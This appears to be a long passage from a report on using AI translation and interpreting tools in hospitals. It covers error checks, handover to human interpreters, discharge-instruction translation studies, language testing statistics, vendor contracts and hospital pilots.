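| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The table of questions came from a method the same researchers describe in *AskQE* (2025). A language model writes questions about the English original, such as "How many tablets?", and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the answers are "two" and "twelve", the reader can see the error without comparing whole sentences. The method's lead over plain back-translation was small enough to be due to chance, and it too misses errors that don't appear in the back-translation. For example, the question "When should the patient take it?" would get the answer "when constipated" both times.

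Even with the best aid, people got nearly a quarter of the decisions wrong, and they were generally worse at spotting faulty translations than at recognising good ones. The participants were members of the public reading sentences with planted errors, so doctors might do better on medical text. But neither experiment tested the harder job of checking speech while a patient waits.

### Automatic scores, second models and transcripts

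Quality estimation is attractive in a clinic because it takes no effort from either speaker. A model trained on translations that people have scored predicts a score for each new one. The main weakness of this method is that a fluent sentence with one wrong word resembles a good sentence. Oksanen cites a test in which even a strong model failed to detect when a negation had been removed or a word had been replaced by its opposite.

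A second model can instead compare the original with the translation and list the differences. In Oksanen's study, a model trained to do this caught most of the planted errors but was weak on units of measurement. A simple rule that compared numbers and units caught the unit errors, but it also flagged harmless rewording. When Oksanen checked the second model's alerts on real Finnish translations, most were false.

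False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare. Suppose 8 of every 100 sentences contain a serious error, and a checker catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the good sentences. About 18 of its 25 alerts would be false. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts, unless the app limited them to matters such as doses and allergies.

*Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of check on medical text. DeepL translated German radiology reports into English, and eight radiologists reviewed the same 30. In one report, "Mehrsklerosierung", increased hardening of tissue, became "multiple sclerosis". The study tested whether software could pick out the 18 reports that at least one radiologist had rated poor or unusable. The methods ranked a report needing review above one that didn't between 51% and 65% of the time, where guessing would score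 50%. In such a small sample, those scores are too low to distinguish from guessing.

When the team counted only the eight reports that at least two radiologists had rated poorly, two general language models did better, at 79% and 77%. Part of the earlier failure was therefore due to the radiologists' ratings, which barely agreed with each other. The two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, are now old, and current ones would probably do better. A check at this level could help decide which text a person reads first, but it would not justify skipping human review.

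Any check that starts from the transcript also can't detect speech recognition errors. If the recogniser drops the patient's "no", a second model will compare the faulty Spanish transcript with an accurate English translation of it and find nothing wrong. Showing the transcript on screen is the best defence against these errors, because patients can see what the system transcribed. But it doesn't help patients who can't read, and it doesn't reveal mistranslations, which made up most of the Mandarin errors in Brandenberger and colleagues' tests.

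Here is how each check would probably handle two of the errors described so far:

| Check | The app misses the "no" in "No me tomé las dos pastillas" | "Constipated" becomes "constipado" |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen transcript | The patient can see that "no" is missing | The English transcript is correct |
| Back-translation | The patient can notice the missing "no" | The English comes back correct |
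| Quality estimate | A high score, because the English matches the faulty Spanish | Probably a high score |
| Second model | No difference to report | May catch it, if told that the patient is from Spain |
| Asking the patient to show | The tablets are still in the box | The patient points to their nose |

### When to hand over

Before the conversation starts, staff need to agree on what will trigger a handover to a human interpreter, because once it is under way it is tempting to try one more sentence with the AI. The thresholds here are a starting point and would need testing.

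| Trigger | When to act |
|---|---|
| The patient asks for a human | At once, without asking why |
| Repeated clarification | The same question fails twice, even after rewording |
| An answer that doesn't fit | It conflicts with the record, a gesture or an earlier answer on something important |
| "Yes" to everything | The patient says yes to a question such as "Where does it hurt?" |
| Missing content | A long answer comes back as a few words, and asking again doesn't help |
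| Distress | The patient cries, goes silent or can't finish sentences |
| A new subject | The conversation turns to consent, bad news, abuse or suicide |
| Low confidence | The software flags a sentence that affects treatment |

Singh and colleagues' triggers for handing over from LingualAI to a human also include emotional conversations and a request from either speaker. Low confidence is a good reason to hand over, but a system can also assign high confidence to a sentence it has misrecognized, so a high score doesn't justify continuing. The human triggers therefore matter more, and any member of staff should be able to act on them.

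Singh and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, that an interpreter could watch the conversation as it happens and correct the machine. Haynes reports that Opalite already lets staff view and correct its translations live. An interpreter who has followed the conversation needs no briefing and can step in within seconds. But if each interpreter watches only one conversation, the clinic needs as many interpreters as before, and an interpreter who watches several may miss an error in one, such as a dropped "not", while reading another.

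### What the interpreter needs to know

The clinician should pause the app, tell the patient that a person is joining, and brief the interpreter in half a minute. The interpreter needs to know:

- the patient's language and, if possible, their country or dialect
- who is in the room and how urgent the problem is
- that a machine has been interpreting, and for how long
- which words or answers caused trouble
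- what staff have already done because of the machine's translation
- what the next part of the conversation is about

Anything that the patient has asked staff to keep from relatives also belongs in the briefing, preferably out of their hearing.

The clinician should then treat what came through the machine as unconfirmed. A tired patient may agree with a read-back such as "You said you have no allergies, correct?" even if it is wrong, so it is better to ask again from the beginning, for example "What happens when you take antibiotics?" The clinician should first check facts that staff have already acted on, then facts they are about to act on, and leave the patient's general background for later.

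The easiest thing to forget to check is what the patient was told. Clinicians know what they said to the machine but not how it was translated, so they should always ask, "What have we told you so far, and what have we asked you to do?" If the app kept a transcript, the interpreter can search it for the source of a discrepancy. When an answer changes, the clinician has to correct the notes and tell anyone who acted on the old version.

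### When nobody can be reached

Staff should keep trying to reach a human interpreter while they use the machine. They can call a second agency, look for a colleague elsewhere in the hospital who speaks the language, and ask which other languages the patient speaks well. Staff can also use phrases that a professional has translated in advance, which Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi suggest building into translation software. These phrases are safest for questions that the patient can answer by pointing or nodding.

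If no human interpreter can be found, the clinician should make only the decisions that can't wait and give only two or three instructions. For a patient going home, these might be how much medicine to take, which symptom means they should return at once, and when somebody will call. The patient can show the dose and point to the symptom on a picture. The clinician should mark the machine-interpreted history as unconfirmed and book the call with an interpreter before the patient leaves. If the patient can't show how to take a dangerous medicine, staff should give it themselves or keep the patient in hospital.

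### One visit, from start to handover

Suppose a 61-year-old woman from Seville, visiting her son in the United States, comes to an emergency department at 9 p.m. with abdominal pain. Her son is at work. The hospital's interpreter line keeps dropping calls, a problem that staff in Contra Costa also described to Haynes. A clerk redials while a nurse opens the app.

The nurse plays a recorded message in Spanish explaining that a machine will interpret until a human interpreter can join. The woman agrees and takes a card she can hold up to ask for a human. When the app tells her to raise her left hand, she does. She says her date of birth, and the translated date matches the one on her wristband.

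The doctor asks where it hurts, and the patient puts her hand on the lower right side. The doctor asks when the pain started. The app translates her answer as "at seven this morning", and she points to the seven on the clock. The doctor asks which medicines she takes, and the app gives her answer as "I have heart symptoms." That doesn't answer the question, so the doctor turns the screen towards her. She shakes her head at the Spanish text, "Tengo síntomas del corazón", and takes a box of Sintrom, a blood thinner widely used in Spain, out of her bag. The app had transcribed its name as "síntomas". The doctor copies the name and strength from the box.

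A few minutes later, another nurse says, "Don't take tonight's tablet." The app misses "Don't", and the screen shows "Take tonight's tablet" in English. The nurse has already turned away when the woman nods.

By 10 p.m. a scan points to appendicitis, and the surgeon wants to operate. They need to discuss consent next, so the doctor stops using the app. At 10.10 the clerk gets through to a video interpreter. The doctor explains that the patient speaks Spanish from Spain, that an app has interpreted for an hour, that it garbled the name of a blood thinner, and that the patient may need surgery tonight.

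The interpreter introduces herself to the patient. The doctor asks again about medicines, allergies and the last meal, and the answers match the notes. Then the doctor asks the patient what staff have told her to do this evening. The patient says a nurse told her to take her tablet, so she took it at half past nine.

The doctor tells the surgeon that the patient has recently taken a dose of a blood thinner, which the surgeon now has to plan for, and then begins the consent conversation through the interpreter. Afterwards the doctor corrects the notes and reports that the app dropped the word "don't", giving the time and the app's version so that someone can find the recording before the hospital deletes it.

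## Written instructions and review by a human translator

The woman from Seville will leave hospital with a sheet about her wound, her blood thinner and her next appointment. How to translate that sheet is a separate decision from how to talk to her. She may still be reading it at home two weeks later, with no nurse to notice that she looks puzzled, so a wrong dose could harm her every day until someone spots it. But a human translator can correct the sheet before she sees it.

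### How many patients get instructions they can read

*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 8% of patients who prefer another language receive discharge instructions in it. The figure comes from *Evaluating the quality and equity of patient hospital discharge instructions* (Austad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which examined 200 records of adults who went home from the general medical wards of one New England hospital between 2017 and 2022. All 100 patients who preferred English got instructions in English. Of the 100 who preferred another language, eight got instructions in that language: four of 20 Spanish speakers, two of 20 Haitian Creole speakers, one of 20 Cape Verdean Creole speakers, one of 20 Vietnamese speakers, and none of the 20 who spoke other languages.

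The researchers took 20 records from each language group regardless of its size, so the 8% isn't that hospital's overall rate. A hospital whose patients mostly speak Spanish would probably have a higher rate. *Unveiling the gaps*, a study of emergency department discharges, found instructions in the patient's language in 55% of cases, but those patients' instructions were less likely to include when to come back (61%, compared with 91% for English speakers). The share varies a lot between hospitals, and 8% is a poor estimate for the whole country.

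### Machine translation of real discharge instructions

Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, compared translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated the instructions into four languages. The team split the text into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words, and other professional translators scored each section from 1 to 5 without being told who or what had translated it. The table lists the machine's average first and the professionals' second. A higher severity score means the errors were less harmful.

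| Language | Fluency | Adequacy | Meaning | Severity of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3.82 / 4.20 | 4.61 / 4.70 | 4.46 / 4.54 | 4.66 / 4.69 |
| Vietnamese | 3.01 / 3.70 | 3.82 / 4.36 | 3.45 / 4.03 | 3.59 / 4.42 |
| Chinese | 3.02 / 3.91 | 4.23 / 4.72 | 3.31 / 4.26 | 3.45 / 4.35 |
| Somali | 2.08 / 3.79 | 2.59 / 4.45 | 2.31 / 4.28 | 2.43 / 4.47 |

The non-inferiority margin was 0.2 points. In Spanish, machine translation met it for adequacy and severity, narrowly missed it for meaning, and failed to meet it for fluency. In the other three languages, it failed to meet the margin on all four measures.

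The scorers also identified clinically significant errors, including errors that would only delay care. In one translation, a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, became a test tube. In another, a warning about changes in sensation after surgery became a warning about "changes in poetry."

| Language | Sections with such an error: machine | Professional | Whole instructions with at least one: machine | Professional |
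|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 of 148 | 10 of 148 | 8 of 34 | 4 of 34 |
| Vietnamese | 60 of 148 | 20 of 148 | 28 of 34 | 13 of 34 |
| Chinese | 77 of 148 | 29 of 148 | 30 of 34 | 20 of 34 |
| Somali | 136 of 148 | 19 of 148 | 33 of 34 | 11 of 34 |

More than half of the professionals' Chinese instructions contained an error that the scorers thought could affect care, so human translations should be checked too. In Spanish, the machine and the professionals made errors in the same number of sections, but the machine's errors appeared in twice as many families' instructions. With only 34 sets of instructions, that difference could be due to chance.

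Vietnamese did much worse here than in Feinberg and colleagues' test of speech, where Google Translate translated it as well as it did Spanish. The two studies used different software and judges, so a hospital can't assume that a language that works in one product will work in another.

Azure AI Translator is a dedicated translation system, not a large language model. The hospital chose it partly because its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent text. The hospital also tried training the system on its own translated leaflets, but this helped only in Vietnamese. The vendor offered no such training for Somali, where the system most needed it.

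### Emergency instructions and reading level

Wu and colleagues tested the September 2024 versions of two general chatbots, ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, and of Google Translate. Emergency doctors wrote four instructions of 65 to 109 words, on abdominal pain, chest pain, a broken wrist and bleeding in pregnancy. Each tool translated them into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, and one hospital translator per language scored the translations.

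| Language | ChatGPT-4 | Copilot | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albanian | 3.75 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Portuguese | 3.94 | 3.69 | 3.63 |
| Vietnamese | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.69 |

Only the gap between ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate in Albanian was statistically significant, and the paper reports inconsistent p-values for it. The translators saw potential harm in two Albanian instructions and one Portuguese instruction from each of Copilot and Google Translate, and in none from ChatGPT-4. The paper's total of five harmful errors doesn't match this breakdown. ChatGPT-4's zero out of 12 is encouraging but weak evidence, because a tool that produces a harmful translation one time in five could still produce 12 translations without a harmful one.

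Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between easier and harder texts, but the four texts ranged only from about a sixth-grade to a ninth-grade reading level, and each was on a different subject. Reading-level formulas also measure word and sentence length, which didn't cause the software's errors. The software had trouble with "PCP" (primary care physician) and "dates", both of which a formula would rate as easy. Google Translate turned "dates" into "appointments" in the Albanian pregnancy instructions.

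AI translation into Spanish again did well in Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues' *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026). Two doctors and two certified interpreters reviewed 100 real instructions that Claude Sonnet 3.5 had translated. They flagged only one, because of its word for "concussion", and then accepted the word as a regional difference. The study did not compare the AI translations with human ones.

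### Whether newer models have been tested

The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four from late 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2. Each translated 22 public leaflets on vaccines and cancer into eight languages and then back into English. Software scored how close the result was in meaning to the original, on a scale where 1 is identical. Haitian Creole, in which older models did badly, scored 0.955, and Spanish scored 0.954.

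No bilingual person checked these translations, however, and the scores don't reliably show whether a translation is safe. When Claude Opus 4.5 translated text back into English, its own translations scored 0.987 and professional ones scored 0.942. A literal translation probably comes back closer to the original wording, whether or not it is better for the patient. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that such scores can miss an invented dose or an omitted "not", and that their data can't justify relaxing human review. The leaflets, unlike a doctor's note to one patient, may also have been in the models' training data.

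Newer models probably make far fewer errors than Azure AI Translator did in Seattle, perhaps even in Somali. But none of these studies covers a model released in 2026, and none had people check the late-2025 models' translations of real discharge instructions.

### What a translator adds

*Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (Brewster, Tse and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of producing a translation. The 20 test passages averaged 75 words and came from instructions that doctors at a children's hospital had written for particular patients. GPT-4o translated each passage into six languages. A professional linguist from LanguageLine then corrected that translation, and a different linguist translated the English from scratch.

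The 42 reviewers were 12 linguists from another company, 16 bilingual doctors and nurses, and 14 bilingual family caregivers, with six to eight for each language. They saw the English beside the three translations, which were in random order, and did not know the source of each. All reviewers scored meaning, risk of harm and overall quality from 1 to 5, and the linguists also scored adequacy and fluency.

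| Language | GPT-4o alone, compared with a professional | Corrected draft, compared with a professional | Minutes to correct | Minutes from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Similar | Better | 9.0 | 16.5 |
| Bengali | Similar (3.6 and 3.5) | Better | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Arabic | Mostly worse | Similar | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Chinese | Mostly worse | Similar | 7.4 | 18.8 |
| Somali | Worse | Similar | 3.9 | 21.0 |
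| Armenian | Worse (2.4 and 3.6) | Better (3.9 and 3.6) | 11.2 | 13.0 |

Correcting a draft took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. Reviewers preferred the corrected draft 46.5% of the time and the professional translation 28.4% of the time. In Armenian, where the drafts were poor, correcting them saved so little time that the difference could be due to chance.

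The Somali result is the most worrying. The Somali drafts were also among the worst, yet the linguist corrected each one in under four minutes, and the linguists who reviewed the corrected versions rated them below the professional translation for adequacy and fluency. The linguist may have trusted the drafts too much, or the short times may reflect differences in how fast individual linguists work. The study can't separate these explanations. Either way, very fast approval of a weak draft should prompt a second check.

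The reviewers agreed only moderately with each other in most languages, and the sample was only 20 short passages. Still, Brewster and colleagues provide good evidence that a human translator can bring a machine draft up to professional standard, even in languages where the draft alone would be unsafe.

### A review procedure

*Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare*, by Lopez, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), proposes a plan for hospitals. Under the plan, according to Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare*, clinicians would write in plain language or have a language model tidy their notes before translation. Tidying can change an instruction, so the clinician should approve the edited English before anyone translates it.

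The first two examples below come from the Seattle study and the others from the emergency study. The last column lists suggested wording that leaves less room for error.

| English wording | How it came out | Safer English |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in sensation | Changes in poetry | Your skin may tingle or feel numb |
| Lethargy | Excessive sleeping | Your child is hard to wake |
| Dates, in a pregnancy | Appointments | The first day of your last period |
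| PCP | Still "PCP" | Dr Lee, your family doctor |

Medicine names should stay in English, as the hospital translators in the emergency study advised, so that the patient can match them to the box. Plain English also helps the patient directly. Many volunteers in the myeloma booklet study misunderstood the treatment even after reading a professional translation.

The machine then drafts the translation in a system the hospital has approved for patient information. A qualified translator compares every sentence of the draft with the English and corrects any errors. Reading only the translation isn't enough, because it can read fluently even when a sentence is missing. Lopez and colleagues say the final review should remain the translator's responsibility. To guard against over-reliance on the machine, they suggest occasionally asking translators to explain why they left a passage unchanged.

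A second person, such as a nurse or pharmacist, then checks the doses, dates and telephone numbers against the English. This person doesn't need to know the language if both versions use the same figures in the same order. Figures, as in "1 time a day", are safer than words, because an English "once" left by mistake in a Spanish sentence means "eleven". In dates, however, the month should be written as a word, because "3/4" could mean March 4 or 3 April. If the second person finds a mismatch, they return the sheet to the translator, since someone who can't read the sentence shouldn't edit it.

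Every page needs a label in the patient's language and in English so that the patient and the next clinician know whether a human has reviewed the page. A professional can translate the labels once for each language.

| Status | Label |
|---|---|
| Not reviewed | A computer translated this page. No human translator has checked it. If it differs from what the interpreter told you, follow the interpreter and call this number. We will send a checked copy by 11 a.m. tomorrow. |
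| Reviewed | A computer translated this page and a qualified translator corrected it on 6 December. It replaces the page dated 5 December. |

The telephone number and the deadline matter more than the warning that the page may contain mistakes, because a patient who reads the warning still can't tell which sentence is wrong.

### The delay and cost of one night's discharges

Suppose a hospital sends home ten patients with limited English in one night: six who read Spanish, two who read Chinese, one who reads Arabic and one who reads Somali. Each has instructions of 243 words, the median length in Seattle. These are about 3.3 times as long as the passages in Brewster and colleagues' study, so the times in the table are the study's times multiplied by 3.3. This may overstate the work a little, because some of the time spent on any document doesn't depend on its length.

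| Language | Patients | Translating from scratch | Correcting a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 55 min |
| Chinese | 2 | 2 h | 50 min |
| Arabic | 1 | 1 h | 10 min |
| Somali | 1 | 1 h 10 min | 15 min |
| Total | 10 | 9 h 30 min | 4 h 10 min |

Five minutes per patient for the second look adds 50 minutes of a nurse's or pharmacist's time.

For a 900-word document in Arabic, *A prospective observational study of machine translation software* gives agency prices of $169 for a full translation and $84 for editing. At those rates, the night's 2,430 words would cost about $456 to translate from scratch or $227 to correct. The prices are more than ten years old, and an agency may charge a minimum for each document, which would raise the cost of ten short sheets considerably.

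Correcting a machine draft saves translators time but may hardly shorten the patient's wait. Correcting a Spanish draft takes about half an hour, 25 minutes less than translating from scratch, but these times, from Brewster and colleagues, exclude the time a document spends in the translation queue. Martos and colleagues report that hospitals get translations back in 90 to 120 minutes at best and more often after several days. A hospital that buys translation software but sends the drafts into the same queue will save money, but its patients will wait almost as long.

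If the Spanish translator starts at 8 a.m. and works through the six drafts, the first is ready at about 8.30 and the last at about 10.55. A patient who went home at 9 p.m. could wait nearly 14 hours. The translator should start with patients who have a new or changed medicine, regardless of when they went home. Writing the instructions earlier would help even more, since doctors often know by the afternoon who is likely to go home that evening.

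### When no translator is free until morning

Much of the sheet may not need translating that night. In Seattle, 27 of the 34 instructions were standard text, which a professional can translate in advance. That leaves only the lines specific to the patient, such as the dose and the appointment.

A telephone interpreter can go through those lines with the patient, who can write them down or, if the interpreter agrees, record the interpreter's voice on a phone. A recording also works for people who can't read their own language. Austad and colleagues suggest this may be relevant for speakers of Haitian and Cape Verdean Creole. The patient should take the English sheet too, because a pharmacist or a bilingual neighbour may need it.

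An unreviewed machine draft is a last resort, partly because US law generally requires human review of text this important. If neither a translator nor an interpreter is available, a labelled Spanish draft from a system that has done well on similar instructions is probably better than a page the patient can't read. A Somali draft from the system tested in Seattle would probably be worse than none, since 33 of its 34 Somali instructions contained a clinically significant error. For a Somali-speaking patient, staff can instead write the dose in figures, draw the times of day beside it and arrange for an interpreter to call in the morning.

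After the translator corrects the draft, the hospital should send the patient the new page and tell them to throw away the old one. If the correction changes a dose, a date or a reason to come back, an interpreter should also call. The patient may already have taken the wrong dose, and the interpreter can ask how they feel.

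## Testing and running the service without losing human interpreters

A hospital has to test whether an app handles a language such as Somali well enough before putting it on anyone's phone, and again whenever the vendor changes the software, because a nurse can't judge this at the bedside. The hospital also has to keep track of its human interpreters, because staff can open the app just as easily when an interpreter is available, even if it was bought for the hours when none is.

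### Testing each language on the hospital's own speech

The best test material comes from real visits. With consent, staff can record visits that a professional interprets, extract what the doctor and patient said, and play those clips to the app later, so that no patient depends on the result. The clips should cover both directions of interpretation, several dialects, and the noise of the rooms where staff will use the app. They should also match the conversations the hospital wants to approve, since good results on meal orders don't justify using the app to interpret a medical history.

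Two bilingual raters per language then mark each clip without knowing whether the app or an interpreter produced it, and a clinician decides which errors are serious. Raters can recognise a synthetic voice, so they should judge meaning from written transcripts before listening to the audio. Automated scores are cheaper, but *What do the metrics mean?* (2026), a critique of such scores for interpreting, argues for judging quality in the setting where the interpreting will be used. Raters are hard to find, though, and Anyaegbuna and colleagues point out that needing a bilingual expert for every language pair limits how much testing is possible.

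The hospital also has to test the exact version that staff will use. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) compared how six language models answered medical questions in English and in Hausa, a West African language. All six did well in English, and a frontier model (one of the most capable available) also did well in Hausa. The kind of model that a clinic with little computing power can run did worse in Hausa, and its mistakes were often fluent and confident. Answering questions is harder than interpreting them, but if an app switches to a smaller model on the phone when the network drops, the hospital should still test the app with both models.

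### How much a clean test proves

Before the test, the hospital should agree on the highest rate of serious errors it will accept. A test with no serious errors doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the clips are independent, the chance that all *n* clips are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

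For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Clips tested | Upper limit with no serious error | Upper limit with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 3% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

So 100 clips with no serious errors rule out only error rates above 3%, and 300 rule out only those above 1%. Even a 1% rate may be too high. If a visit contains 50 clips of a sentence or two each, about 40% of visits would have at least one serious error. That might be tolerable in conversations about directions and meals, but not in conversations about insulin.

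Human interpreters could also struggle to pass such a test. In Feinberg and colleagues' comparison, the five interpreters other than the Amharic one made one serious error in 70 long passages, which gives an upper limit of 6.6% for their rate of serious errors. Testing the hospital's own interpreters on the same clips would show whether the test's limit is realistic.

Demanding a perfect score also rejects good systems. An app with a true serious-error rate of 0.2% would get through 300 clips without a serious error only 55% of the time. A larger test that allows a few errors is fairer. Three serious errors in 775 clips also give an upper limit of 1%, and the same app would make three or fewer 93% of the time. The hospital has to choose the number of clips beforehand, because anyone who keeps adding clips until the result looks good will eventually approve a bad app.

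### Languages with few speakers

Suppose a hospital gets 20 visits a year from Khmu speakers and collects five clips from each visit. If everyone consents, it will have 100 clips after a year. Finding no errors in those clips would rule out only error rates above 3%, and by then the vendor will probably have replaced the model.

The upper limit is higher if those visits come from only five people, because the app's results on clips from the same person tend to be similar. With *m* clips per person and a correlation of *r* between them, *n* clips carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. At a modest correlation of 0.1, 100 clips from five people are equivalent to about 34 independent clips, and the upper limit rises to nearly 9%.

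Testing many languages also takes a lot of work. *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times* (Mc Donagh, 2026) reports that another Dublin hospital, Tallaght, needed interpreters in 64 languages over 17 months. If two raters each spent three minutes on each of 300 clips per language, testing all 64 would take 1,920 hours, roughly a full-time year. Hospitals could share that work, and for rare languages they would also have to pool recordings.

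A hospital that can't test AI interpreting in Khmu should leave the language off its approved list. It could still let staff use it as a last resort, with "untested" shown on the screen. If the hospital finds two qualified Khmu raters, it should also ask whether they would work as interpreters.

### What to put in the contract

The vendor holds much of the information a hospital needs about an app after launch, so the hospital has to secure access to it before signing the contract. The time periods below are suggestions.

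| Matter | Term to ask for |
|---|---|
| Recordings | The hospital decides what the vendor keeps, where and for how long |
| Reuse | No training or marketing use without the patient's separate consent |
| Other companies | A list of every company that receives the speech |
| Updates | 30 days' notice, with the old version available until retesting is finished |
| Serious errors | A warning within a day when any customer reports one in a language the hospital uses |
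| Reaching a human | A maximum wait for each language, at night as well as by day |
| Monthly report | Conversations, failures and handovers, by language |

*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* warns that companies may use patients' speech for marketing or to train their systems, and that patients may not know a third party receives it. Privacy terms vary by product, even within one company. According to Haynes, Google won't sign the contract that US privacy law requires for the free Google Translate app, though it will for some of its paid cloud services. Apple won't sign one for translation through its AirPods. Microsoft's translation tools can comply if the hospital has a signed agreement and sets them up properly.

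A hospital may find it hard to get advance notice of updates, because a small vendor that builds on another company's model may learn of a change only when it happens. The hospital can then at least require the vendor to log the model version used in every conversation and to report any change the same day.

Retesting is cheaper than the first test because the hospital can replay the old clips and raters need to mark only the outputs that changed. The hospital should keep the clips from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the software to them. It should also add some new clips each year.

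### Checks after launch

Incident reports are necessary, but they mostly capture mistakes that somebody noticed. A wrong dose stated fluently usually goes unreported, so the hospital also needs bilingual reviewers to listen to a random sample of conversations. To make this possible, it has to keep recordings made with consent for a few weeks.

The sample should include a set number of conversations in each language. Suppose the app interprets 2,000 conversations a month, of which 20 are in Burmese. A random 5% sample would contain 100 conversations and, on average, one in Burmese. If reviewers instead checked 50 in Spanish and all 20 in Burmese, they would spend less time and learn far more about the language where the app is more likely to fail.

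Hospitals should measure the time to reach a human interpreter from the moment staff press the button to the interpreter's first words. They should include unanswered calls, since averaging only the successful ones makes the service look faster when difficult calls fail. *Equiti Acquires Lexi AI* (Pennic, 2026) describes a vendor's promise that clinicians can switch from AI to a live interpreter without interrupting the visit. A manager can check such a promise by trying the switch at 3 a.m. in several languages.

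Regular measurement may itself improve the service. *Increasing Interpreter Use for Pediatric Cardiology Units* describes a hospital project that combined monthly audits with interpreter tablets in patients' rooms and education for parents. Among emergencies with parents present, the share with an interpreter recorded in the notes rose from 28% to 94%. Some of the rise may reflect better note-keeping, which would still make the next audit more reliable. Neither patients' stays, which averaged 11 days, nor ward rounds got longer.

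### What hospitals have disclosed

Hospitals have announced far more trials than results. The most informative published test of live use seems to be from Fairfield Hospital in Sydney. *The feasibility of using artificial intelligence-powered translation software* (Chow, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of an app at routine appointments with ten Arabic-speaking pregnant women in June and July 2025. Sensibly, a professional interpreter sat in the room to watch for dangerous mistakes while the app interpreted.

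| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Women satisfied or very satisfied | 5 of 10 |
| Women who reported no difficulty compared with a human interpreter | 6 of 10 |
| Women who would choose the app next time | 3 of 10 |
| Consultations in which the app kept the meaning | 1 of 10 |
| Consultations with factual errors | 6 of 10 |
| Consultations with errors that might cause harm | 4 of 10 |

These were low-risk visits, the kind for which hospitals often propose AI. Because the study included only ten women, the true share of consultations with potentially harmful errors could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, but even 12% would be alarming. The interpreters knew they were judging a machine that might one day compete with them, and one of them made nine of the ten assessments. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the scores harsher.

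A hospital can't monitor an app with satisfaction surveys. Half the women were satisfied with an app that, in the interpreters' judgement, almost never conveyed the full meaning. Some practical problems were easier to fix. The hospital's guest Wi-Fi delayed the translations until the team switched to a mobile connection, and women who weren't sure when to speak talked over the app.

Monash Health, a large public health service in Melbourne, is running a much bigger trial. Its *Partnering to develop and rollout world-leading AI language translation tool in hospitals* describes an app that the service is developing with the company Heidi, initially for ten common languages. In the area Monash Health serves, 45% of patients speak a language other than English at home. Professional interpreters will still handle complex or sensitive conversations. Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi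 AI translation in hospitals*, adds that the aim is to test everyday communication without replacing the interpreting service.

Neither account names the ten languages or gives error rates, and no results appear to have come out since the June 2026 announcement. A search for them may turn up *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a pilot from Monash University and Monash Health. It tested written summaries of consultations, so it can't substitute for results from the Heidi trial.

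St James's Hospital in Dublin booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, or about 26 times a day. Most interpreters came in person, and most assignments took less than an hour. Mc Donagh reports 1,852 bookings for Ukrainian, 1,564 for Russian, 1,456 for Romanian, 1,033 for Portuguese and 690 for Polish. In the summer of 2026, the hospital asked technology companies for quotations by 22 July. It wanted a tool that staff could use immediately for urgent communication, and in short appointments with quick questions about medical history.

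Those two uses need different tests. In an emergency, there may be no interpreter available, but the hospital could have booked one for a short appointment. Even the answer to a quick question such as "Are you allergic to anything?" can be dangerous to mistranslate. The hospital listed ease of use, translation quality in a medical context and compliance with European privacy law as essential. Its top five languages account for 70% of bookings, so five sets of test clips could cover most of its demand. It does not appear to have published a winner or any test results.

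In September 2024, Northern Ireland's Southern Trust began a six-month pilot of a handheld translator that covered up to 108 languages, in two emergency departments and at least 20 GP practices. Digital Health's *Translation tech for patients trialled in Northern Ireland* (2024) says staff would use it when a patient arrived without an interpreter or when no interpreter could make an urgent appointment. A manager called the feedback "overwhelmingly positive" a week after the GP practices received the device, which is too early to mean much. No evaluation seems to have followed.

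In the United States, the technology has spread well beyond pilots. Haynes lists one vendor, No Barrier, at more than 150 sites in 12 states. If even a few of those sites published their error rates by language, other hospitals would have much better evidence.

### The argument about substitution

*Ethical Risks and Structural Implications of AI-Mediated Medical Interpreting* argues that routinely replacing interpreters with AI would make a lower standard of care normal for patients who prefer a language other than English. English-speaking patients would still talk directly to their doctors, while others would get a system that fails most often in the languages with the least data.

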